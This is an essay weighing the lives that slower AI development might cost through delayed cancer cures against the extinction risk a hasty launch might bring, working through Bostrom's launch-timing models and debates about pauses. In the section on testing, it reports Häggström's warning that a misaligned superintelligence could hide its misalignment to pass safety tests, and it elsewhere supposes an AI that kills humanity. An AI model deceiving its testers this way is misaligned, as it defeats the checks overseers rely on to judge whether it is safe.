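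If his medical forecast is right, taking that time would lead to many deaths. Suppose that cures for most major diseases would prevent half of all deaths, that all of these cures depend on frontier models, and that each day of delay in AI delays them by a day. One extra year would then lead to 31 million more deaths, and two years to 62 million. In November Amodei rejected a complete pause, partly because of AI's benefits.

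An earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei 2024), gives some support to the assumption about timing. Its forecast period of five to ten years starts only once "powerful AI" exists, meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can direct experiments, and can run as millions of copies. If that AI arrives a year late and progress then takes just as long, the cures also arrive a year late. But Amodei also warned that the response time of the physical world might limit such a system, and this limit is central to the case against his forecast.

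### Patients, trials and data

Emma Pierson, a professor of AI whom Amodei once mentored, would benefit from a cure more than most people. She carries a mutation that gives her a one in four risk of breast cancer by age 40, twice the average woman's lifetime risk. At 35, she has just had her ovaries removed, which brought on menopause and left her unable to bear children naturally. Counts of deaths leave out losses like these, which an earlier cure might have prevented.

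Pierson nevertheless hopes that more powerful AI will arrive late, as she explains in *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (The Atlantic, June 2026). She does not expect AI to cure cancer soon. AI has made the most progress in fields such as chess, mathematics and coding, where it can experiment freely and generate as much data as it needs. Data on cancer are scarce because they come from laboratory experiments and clinical trials, which can't run at the speed of a computer. She says that most experts in a survey she advised also expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. She would still welcome more powerful AI if curing cancer were its only effect, but she fears its other effects.

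Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute who lost her father to cancer, had made a similar argument earlier in the year on a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology. AI can propose any number of new molecules, she says, but it can't create more patients to test them on. She points out that covid shows symptoms within about ten days of exposure, so researchers could test vaccines quickly, but trials for cancer or Alzheimer's usually have to follow patients for five or six years. More than 90% of treatments that work in mice fail in people, and the United States doesn't have a national pool of genetic and imaging data on cancer.

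When drugs fail in people, AI prevents fewer deaths, so p is smaller. But slow trials don't reduce d. If an AI designs a drug a year late and the trial takes six years either way, patients still get the drug a year late.

A shortage of trials is different, because a queue of untested drugs can absorb a delay. Suppose that hospitals can test 100 cancer drugs a year and AI designs 300. After three years, 600 drugs are waiting. If AI then designed nothing for a year, hospitals would still test 100 drugs, and patients would be worse off only to the extent that the missing designs would have been better than those already in the queue. A halt before the queue formed would do more harm. Javorsky believes that medicine already has such a bottleneck. Medical knowledge has grown enormously, she says, but the number of new treatments approved has stayed roughly flat, and there are more scientists than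 laboratories can support.

Defenders of Amodei's forecast can reply that better AI would also choose better drugs to test. If twice as many drugs passed their trials, the same number of patients and hospitals would be enough to produce twice as many treatments. AI that could run laboratory equipment might also produce some of the data that Pierson finds lacking, but not the data that can only come from patients.

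Even a successful treatment doesn't reach everyone. *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (Demsas, 2026) links to reports that modern drugs cure 95% of hepatitis C patients who take them, but two-thirds of patients don't get proper treatment. At those rates, the drugs cure only about a third of patients. Javorsky adds that companies have abandoned promising antibiotics, including some discovered with AI, because doctors would use them too sparingly to repay the cost of approval. An estimate will therefore be too high if it sets p by what a cure could do in principle.

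Cancer kills nearly 10 million people a year, or about 27,000 a day. According to Pierson, Amodei suggested in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI might reduce cancer deaths by 95%. That would prevent about 26,000 deaths a day, so a delay of two to three days would cause 52,000 to 78,000 more deaths. If the treatments reached only a third of patients, as with hepatitis C, the delay would cause roughly 17,000 to 26,000.

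### Which cures need frontier models

Javorsky argues that the AI now helping patients is mostly specialised. Start-ups and universities train programs on carefully chosen data to read mammograms, predict whether a drug will be toxic, or check whether a surgeon has removed a whole tumour. If specialised programs can deliver most of the gains, f is small even if p is large.

Demsas is more hopeful about AI and cancer, but her best example supports Javorsky on this point. Nearly all patients with localised breast cancer survive for five years, compared with about a third of those whose cancer has spread, so finding tumours earlier could save many lives. She links to a trial in which detection software contributed to a 12% fall in cancers that appeared between screenings. Her colleague Kelsey Piper, who expects AI to transform the world, doubts that language models will do as much for cancer.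 She argues that they are best at tasks whose answers someone can check, and that much of cancer research doesn't consist of such tasks.

But frontier models can also help the people who build specialised tools. Pierson's students used to write code to analyse medical data, and now they describe the analysis in plain English and AI writes the code. ASCO AI in Oncology's *From Task-Specific Tools to Generalist Models* (2026) describes a review that recommends combining scans, pathology, molecular data and clinical records in one generalist model. The review cautions that processing more data does not guarantee clinically useful results. A generalist model for cancer medicine is not necessarily a frontier model, and hospitals might be able to train it without exceeding a limit on computing power.

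The dangers of frontier models also limit their medical value. Pierson writes that when Anthropic released Fable 5, it blocked the model from answering most basic biology questions for fear that someone would use it to make a bioweapon. This temporary restriction made the model less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. If a delay gave companies time to build safeguards that better distinguish cancer researchers from terrorists, they could relax such restrictions, and doctors might recover some of the time lost to the delay.

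Javorsky goes further and argues that the race to build superintelligence takes money away from medicine. She says companies will spend more than $540 billion on it in 2026, while the budget of the National Cancer Institute, the main American funder of cancer research, is $7.2 billion. If slower AI freed some of that money for medicine, certain cures could arrive earlier, making d negative for them. But investors who stopped funding data centres might put their money into housing or government bonds, so the comparison doesn't show that cancer research would gain any funding.

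### What AI-designed drugs have achieved so far

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest was zasocitinib, on which the agency expects to decide in early 2027. Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is disputed, because the company that discovered it combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. McTiernan (2026), in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*, reports that rentosertib, which AI designed, reached the last stage of testing in July. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, and Walter Williams blamed the FDA for 150,000 deaths from that disease.

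Few AI-discovered drugs have reached clinical trials, and some have failed, including a candidate for the nerve disease ALS. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, writes that AI-discovered drugs do better than others in phase 1, which mainly tests safety, but may not keep that advantage later. By the tracker's figures, about 70% of all drugs pass phase 1, 33% of those pass phase 2, and 25% to 30% of those pass phase 3, so about six in 100 pass all three. If every drug passed phase 1 and nothing else changed, about nine in 100 would pass all three. To raise that number much further, AI has to find more drugs that work in patients, which the later phases test.

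This record is weak evidence against Amodei's forecast, because the drugs now in late trials came from older, less capable AI. It is more useful for estimating when a delay would cause deaths. A pause can't delay the design of drugs that already exist, and a drug designed in 2027 would rarely reach patients before 2030. Most deaths from slower AI drug design would therefore come in the 2030s or later, though delaying software that doctors can use immediately could cause deaths sooner.

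Estimates of the toll vary widely with the assumptions behind them. An optimist might think that AI could prevent half of all deaths, that 90% of those could be prevented only with frontier models, and that a one-year delay to AI would delay cures by a full year. That delay would then cause about 28 million deaths. A sceptic might think that AI could prevent 5% of deaths, that a fifth of those would require frontier models, and that cures would arrive only three months later because shortages elsewhere would hold them up anyway. The delay would then cause about 155,000 deaths. The optimist's estimate is 180 times the sceptic's, and the evidence from trials does not rule out either.

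Barnett, in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, is reluctant to accept "massive, concrete harms on people alive today" in exchange for speculative benefits. The patients are real, but the number who would die because of slower AI is also speculative so far. Still, even the sceptic's estimate is too large for a government to ignore when it decides whether to delay AI for a year.

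## Temporary delay against permanent loss

People who want to slow AI down often argue that a delay is temporary, whereas extinction is permanent. If governments hold back superintelligence for five years, a cure that would have arrived in 2040 arrives in 2045, and people who fall ill after that lose nothing. If a launch kills everyone, nobody is left to try again. Waiting also keeps open the option of launching later, while a launch may be impossible to undo. Wesseler and Zilberman estimated the monetary value of the same kind of option in their study of Golden Rice in India.

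The usual reply is that a delay is temporary only for people who outlive it. For someone who dies in the third year, a five-year pause is no different from a permanent one. About 310 million people die in five years, and their deaths are as permanent as deaths in an AI catastrophe.

If we count only deaths, then, irreversibility favours neither side, and only the number of deaths matters. An AI that killed everyone would kill eight billion people, about 26 times the 310 million who die in five years. If a safe superintelligence could have prevented all 310 million deaths, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about four percentage points to prevent more deaths than it allowed. If it could have prevented only a tenth of them, 0.4 points would be enough. Even Barnett accepts trades of this kind. He would delay AI by a year to lower the chance of extinction by ten points,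 but not by ten years to lower it by one point.

Unlike eight billion separate deaths, extinction also prevents anyone from being born afterwards. People disagree about how much that should count.

### Astronomical waste

Bostrom took the impersonal view in his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste: The Opportunity Cost of Delayed Technological Development*. On that view, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. Each year of delay means that fewer people ever get to live, but that loss is tiny compared with losing the whole of a very long future.

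If civilisation could last a billion years and every year were equally valuable, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of the total. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of the total on average, so it would be worth a delay of ten million years. On this scale, the deaths of 310 million people in five years count for almost nothing, and many readers will take that as a reason to doubt the view.

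Häggström shares some of that doubt, though he is one of the strongest advocates of caution. In a later paper, Bostrom valued cutting existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point at more than a hundred million lives. Häggström wrote in a 2016 book that he felt extremely uneasy about politicians taking this literally as a guide to policy. He now says the same, more forcefully, about Bostrom's 2026 paper, which mostly favours speed.

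Barnett objects that the reasoning in *Astronomical Waste* fits an asteroid better than an AI. An asteroid could leave the Earth lifeless, but an AI that destroyed humanity would still exist, and it might build its own civilisation and spread through space. That would be a disaster for the eight billion people it killed, but it would not leave the future empty. He therefore wants to weigh those eight billion lives against the billions that AI could save or improve, and to leave out the astronomical numbers of possible future lives.

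One answer is that AIs might have no conscious experience, in which case their civilisation would contain no well-being. Barnett sees no reason why only biological brains could produce minds that matter. But even if AIs are conscious, his argument removes the astronomical numbers only if the AI's future would be at least as good as ours, or if we have no idea which would be better. If an AI civilisation were 99% as valuable as a human one, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of 100,000 years in the example above.

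Barnett also doubts that anyone can predict how a delay would change the world over billions of years. He says advocates of delay have to show that it would put humanity on a lastingly better path, rather than just postpone a transition to an AI-controlled world that will happen anyway. This is his better argument, because the value of an AI civilisation is uncertain. It is less convincing about extinction itself, because extinction is permanent.

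### From 40 years to 1,400

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom leaves future generations aside and asks what would be best for people alive now. He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it.

Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. That is roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth, 73, and the median age, a little over 30. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If a launch has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

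(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The general version uses the mortality hazard, which is the chance of dying in a given year. If the hazard stays constant at m, people live for 1/m years on average. Let m₀ be the hazard before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the hazard after a successful one (1/1,400), and let q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. A launch then increases the expected amount of good life when

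x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

The result depends on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence did not slow ageing and raised life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If each of those years were also twice as good, the threshold would rise to 67%.

Replying to a commenter, Bostrom says it would be misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" based on this calculation, which leaves out much that matters. The calculation also compares launching now only with never launching. A patient may be right to prefer an operation with a 50% death rate to no operation, but still be foolish to have it today if a better surgeon arrives next month.

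### How long to wait

In Bostrom's next model, safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe, p, by a fraction r each year, while people go on dying at rate m₀.

If the risk is 10% today and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one more year changes an average person's life expectancy in three ways. She lives through the year, which adds one year. The launch becomes one percentage point safer, which adds 1% of 1,400 years, or 14. But she has a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, and so of missing a 90% chance of another 1,400 years, which subtracts 31.5 years. The wait adds 15 years and subtracts more than twice as many, so it is better to launch now.

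Dividing each of these amounts by 1,400 gives a general rule. Waiting pays as long as

r × p + m₁ > m₀ × (1 − p).

The best moment to launch is when the two sides become equal. If the risk today is p₀, that happens after

t = (1/r) × ln(p₀ × (m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁))

years, which is the formula in Bostrom's appendix. The formula treats the risk as falling continuously, so a fall of 10% a year corresponds to r = 0.105. If the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the best time is now.

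The weak point is m₀. A constant hazard of 1/40 gives the right average lifespan, but it implies that 2.5% of people, or about 200 million, die each year. The actual number is about 62 million, or roughly 0.75%. Death rates rise steeply with age, so most people have a low risk of dying in the next few years and a much higher risk later. The important number for a short delay is how many people would die during it, and Bostrom's figure overstates that number more than threefold.

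If the chance of dying during the year is 0.75% instead, it lowers the average person's life expectancy by about 9.5 years, while waiting still adds 15. The same formula then gives a wait of 4.8 years, by which time the risk has fallen to 6%.

| Risk today | Yearly fall in risk | Best wait if 2.5% of people die each year | Best wait if 0.75% die each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
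| 10% | 10% | None | 4.8 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 20 years |
| 10% | 50% | 1.6 years | 3.4 years |
| 10% | 1% | None | None |

The last column has the opposite fault, because a constant annual death rate of 0.75% implies that people would live another 133 years on average without AI. More of the people now alive will die each year as they age, so the waits of 11 and 20 years are too long, and the wait of 4.8 years is probably also a little too long. But the correction is large enough to reverse the advice for someone who puts the risk at 10%.

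Neither death rate justifies waiting if safety research achieves very little, as in the last row, where a year's delay lowers the launch risk by only a tenth of a percentage point. Very fast safety progress also shortens the wait, because the risk soon becomes small. Bostrom finds that long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate pace.

An impersonal version of the rule replaces people's yearly chance of dying with the yearly chance, s, that something other than AI destroys humanity. It assumes that a safe superintelligence would remove that danger. Waiting is then better as long as r × p > s × (1 − p). Binder (2021) used this kind of model in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

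If the risk from AI starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 22 years when other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and 16 months when that chance is 1%. So concern for future generations justifies a long delay only if the world is fairly safe without superintelligence. Disasters from which humanity would recover don't count toward this yearly chance, however many people they kill. Binder adds that selfish actors who want to survive should accept larger risks than would be rational for humanity, which is worrying if companies make the decision.

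### Discounting and risk aversion

So far a year of life in the 31st century has counted as much as next year. Bostrom also tries discounting future years by 3% annually, so that a year of life about 23 years from now counts half as much as one today. He then adds the assumption that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and finally some aversion to risk. With safety research lowering the risk by 10% a year, these are the best waits:

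| Assumptions | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discounting | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 3% discounting, life twice as good after launch | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, with risk aversion | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting future years matters more than the table suggests. It shrinks the 1,400 years to the equivalent of about 33, and the 40 years to about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, and the risk of catastrophe below which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure therefore depends on people caring about the distant part of a very long life as much as about next year.

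The last row assumes that people value extra years less the more they already have. Most of us would refuse a coin toss that doubled our remaining life on heads and killed us on tails. Bostrom uses an estimate from health economics that doubling the life ahead makes it only about 67% more valuable, so the coin toss is worth about 84% as much as keeping the life one has. But that estimate comes from choices about ordinary lifespans, and nobody knows whether it holds for a life of many centuries.

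Even in the cautious version, if the risk of killing everyone starts at 50%, the best time to launch is when it has fallen to about 21%. After that, waiting for a safer launch would lose more expected life than it saved.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety researchers can study only weaker systems until artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They can then examine AGI itself, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress just after AGI becomes ready to deploy. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three and a half months, 25% a year for the next twelve months, 5% or 10% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that.

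At those rates, the risk drops by 30% in the first few months and by almost half within 1.3 years. Five more years at the 5% rate remove less than a quarter of the remaining risk. If AGI were ready today with a 20% risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years, after which the risk would be about 10%. With an initial risk of 5%, the best pause would be three and a half months, and with an initial risk of 80%, it would be more than six years.

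Bostrom also lets the decision-maker choose how fast to build AGI. In one scenario AGI is ten years away, the risk today is 20%, and safety research lowers it by 5% a year in the meantime. The best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to build AGI at once and then pause for 1.3 years.

We can check this plan against actual death rates. If AGI takes the full ten years and a short pause follows, the risk at launch is about 8%. The faster plan raises it to about 10% but brings the launch nine years earlier. Two extra points of risk amount to about 170 million expected deaths, while some 560 million people die in nine years. The faster plan results in fewer expected deaths if superintelligence could prevent nearly all of those 560 million, but the two plans are about equal if it could prevent only 30%.

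The comparison also depends on the size of the burst of safety progress, which nobody has measured. Amodei's point about the weak models of 2023 gives some reason to expect a burst. But if it were half as large as assumed, hurrying towards AGI would trade ten years of steady work for much less progress.

A company that develops AI quickly must also be able to pause. Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. He also says that any lead today is only a few months. That might cover a pause of three and a half months but not one of 1.3 years, so the pause he recommends would often require agreement between rivals, and racing beforehand makes such an agreement harder to reach.

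In the most elaborate version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, but tests provide clues. Developers launch after good results and wait after bad ones. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing delays the average launch from 1.5 to 3 years after AGI is ready and lowers the average risk from 15% to 11.5%. In another, testing brings the average launch forward by two years and raises the risk slightly.

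In these models, more dangerous systems fail tests more often, but real tests may not work that way. Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence might understand its situation well enough to hide its misalignment. The most dangerous systems could then be the most likely to pass, and good results would be no reason to launch early.

### Who gets the extra years

All of these models give the average person the same long life. One commenter on Bostrom's paper asks what would happen if only billionaires got it. If 3,000 people gained 1,360 years each, average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours, and the highest risk worth taking to raise that average would fall from 97% to about one in 80,000. But access would have to be very unequal to make so much difference. If a tenth of humanity benefited, the highest risk worth taking would still be 77%, even though the other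 nine-tenths would be risking their lives without benefiting.

Bostrom discusses another inequality, in how long people can wait. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and may not live to see a later one. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as many ethicists recommend, makes the best launch date earlier. The date would be later under what he calls the "full cup" view, that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from more years. He rejects that view here because people dislike the prospect of extra years mainly when they expect to spend them ill and lonely.

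Some commenters think a failed launch could be worse than death. If a few powerful people controlled the AI, everyone else might live in servitude with no way out. The basic model counts failure as zero further years of life. If failure instead counted as minus 1,400 good years, launching now would beat never launching only if the chance of failure were below about 49%, rather than 97%. Bostrom points out that the model also errs in the other direction, because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone.

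Other commenters argue that medicine might advance without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that this could greatly change the answer. He writes that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years to launch AGI, because most people now alive could expect to live to see it. One commenter complains that the paper models safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom responded to a similar point by saying that progress against ageing has so far been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

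Cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them, could in principle make deaths during a delay temporary too. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that present methods preserve people well enough to be revived, but hardly anyone signs up.

### People who care about more than their own lives

Apart from the lack of consent, Häggström's main objection is that Bostrom counts only people alive today, and counts their well-being rather than what they want. He says an ordinary person would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Launching the AI anyway, on the grounds that people misunderstand their own interests, would be paternalism.

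Parents want their children to grow up, and that is a reason for caution. Bostrom answers that people also want their own parents to survive, which is a reason for speed, and he thinks the two may roughly cancel out. That may be right about relatives who are alive today, but no opposite wish balances the wish for humanity to continue.

One commenter tested how much that wish would matter by rebuilding the basic model. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, a self-interested population launches after eight months and can expect to live for about 1,120 more years. If people would give up a tenth of those years to make humanity's survival more likely, they would wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. In every case the commenter tried, with initial risks from 1% to 99%, this sacrifice postponed the launch by at least four years. The sacrifice achieves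 nothing if safety research makes no progress.

It isn't clear that most people would give up a tenth. Another commenter cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants who were asked the simplest version of the question did not find human extinction uniquely bad. The commenter adds that falling birth rates suggest people have limited concern for future generations. But people can have few children and still want the human race to survive. Those who would give up even a small part of a very long life for that have a reason to wait.

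A harsher critic argues that if earlier generations had followed Bostrom's reasoning and gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, humanity would probably have died out long ago. The analogy is imperfect, because alchemists had no realistic chance of curing old age and would have seen this if they had estimated the probabilities honestly. Still, any generation that valued only its own members would take the gamble as soon as the odds favoured them, however much it harmed the people who came after.

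Bostrom replies that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, or as his view all things considered. He says it may be one part of a more complicated ethics, and that it is worth working out what each part implies on its own. He had planned a companion analysis that included future generations but set it aside, and admits it may never get done. The paper also says that it does not by itself support any particular policy.

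Häggström calls such disclaimers a deniability clause and holds Bostrom responsible for choosing which half to publish first. His complaint is about influence. It has some merit, since "97%" is easier to quote than the conditions attached to it, but it doesn't show that the calculation is wrong. A reader who gives some weight to future people can treat Bostrom's waits as too short and lengthen them, as the commenter with the rebuilt model did.

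### Whether a pause would end

The argument that a delay is temporary fails if the delay never ends. How much this possibility matters depends on how dangerous a launch would be.

In the earlier example, with a 10% risk and an actual death rate of 0.75%, launching now gives people a life expectancy of 1,260 years, and waiting 4.8 years raises it to about 1,274. If the pause became permanent, life expectancy would be only about 40 years, so a chance of just over 1% of that happening would cancel the benefit of waiting. If the risk is 50% today, however, a ten-year wait raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 1,080, so waiting is worthwhile even with a one in three chance that the pause never ends.

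On the impersonal view, a pause can be worthwhile even with a higher risk of becoming permanent. In the first example, waiting raises the chance of a safe launch from 90% to 94%. Even if a world without superintelligence were as great a loss as extinction, the pause would be worthwhile unless it had more than a 4% chance of becoming permanent. If such a world kept half the value of a good future, the limit would be about 9%.

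Bostrom describes several ways a pause could last too long. People may resolve to launch and then decide "not today" each time the date comes, like swimmers facing cold water. Each new group of leaders may be healthy and middle-aged, with decades to spare, and so find its own reasons to wait. A political movement that made the idea of superintelligence shameful could turn a short moratorium into a ban. The AI winter that wolajacy predicts could also make a pause last too long.

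One commenter also argues that if the model's recommended wait is three years today, it will still be three years next year, and the launch will never come. This is wrong as long as safety research succeeds, because the risk falls over the year and the remaining wait gets shorter, reaching zero on the original date. If research stops making progress, the rule gives no reason to keep waiting, unless the danger is so great that it would be better never to launch. People who followed the rule would not drift into a permanent pause, though real governments might.

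Bostrom himself thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, unless one dominant developer or an international body controls the timing. A permanent ban would also require every later government to keep it, whereas extinction is irreversible. If a ban ended after sixty years, humanity would have lost only those sixty years. That difference matters to anyone who cares about future generations, but it offers little to most people alive today, who would be dead by then.

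Some pauses end quickly and others persist. American regulators lifted their pause on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after ten days, but the Philippine court order against Golden Rice, which requires a certainty nobody can supply, has been in force since April 2024. These cases suggest that a pause is more likely to end when it depends on a question somebody can answer. One opponent of Bostrom's argument says a global pause on AI should end when there is a worldwide consensus that AI is safe, or that the risk is worth taking. A pause on those terms could last a very long time, because experts have disagreed about the danger for years.

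A pause can also make the eventual launch more dangerous. If chips and algorithms keep improving while governments forbid large training runs, developers could make a sudden leap when the ban ends, before anyone had practice living with slightly weaker systems. In the notation above, r would then be negative, and people would die during the delay without anyone becoming safer. The same opponent replies that a proper pause would also stop work on chips and algorithms.

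That would require much stricter enforcement, which Bostrom points out would make a pause more likely to become permanent. A loose pause tends to end by itself because someone carries on developing AI, but this may be the least careful developer or the least cooperative state. A tight global ban prevents this, but it leaves nowhere for development to continue. He sees some promise in a narrower agreement, in which the United States and China would both suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI data centres were idle.
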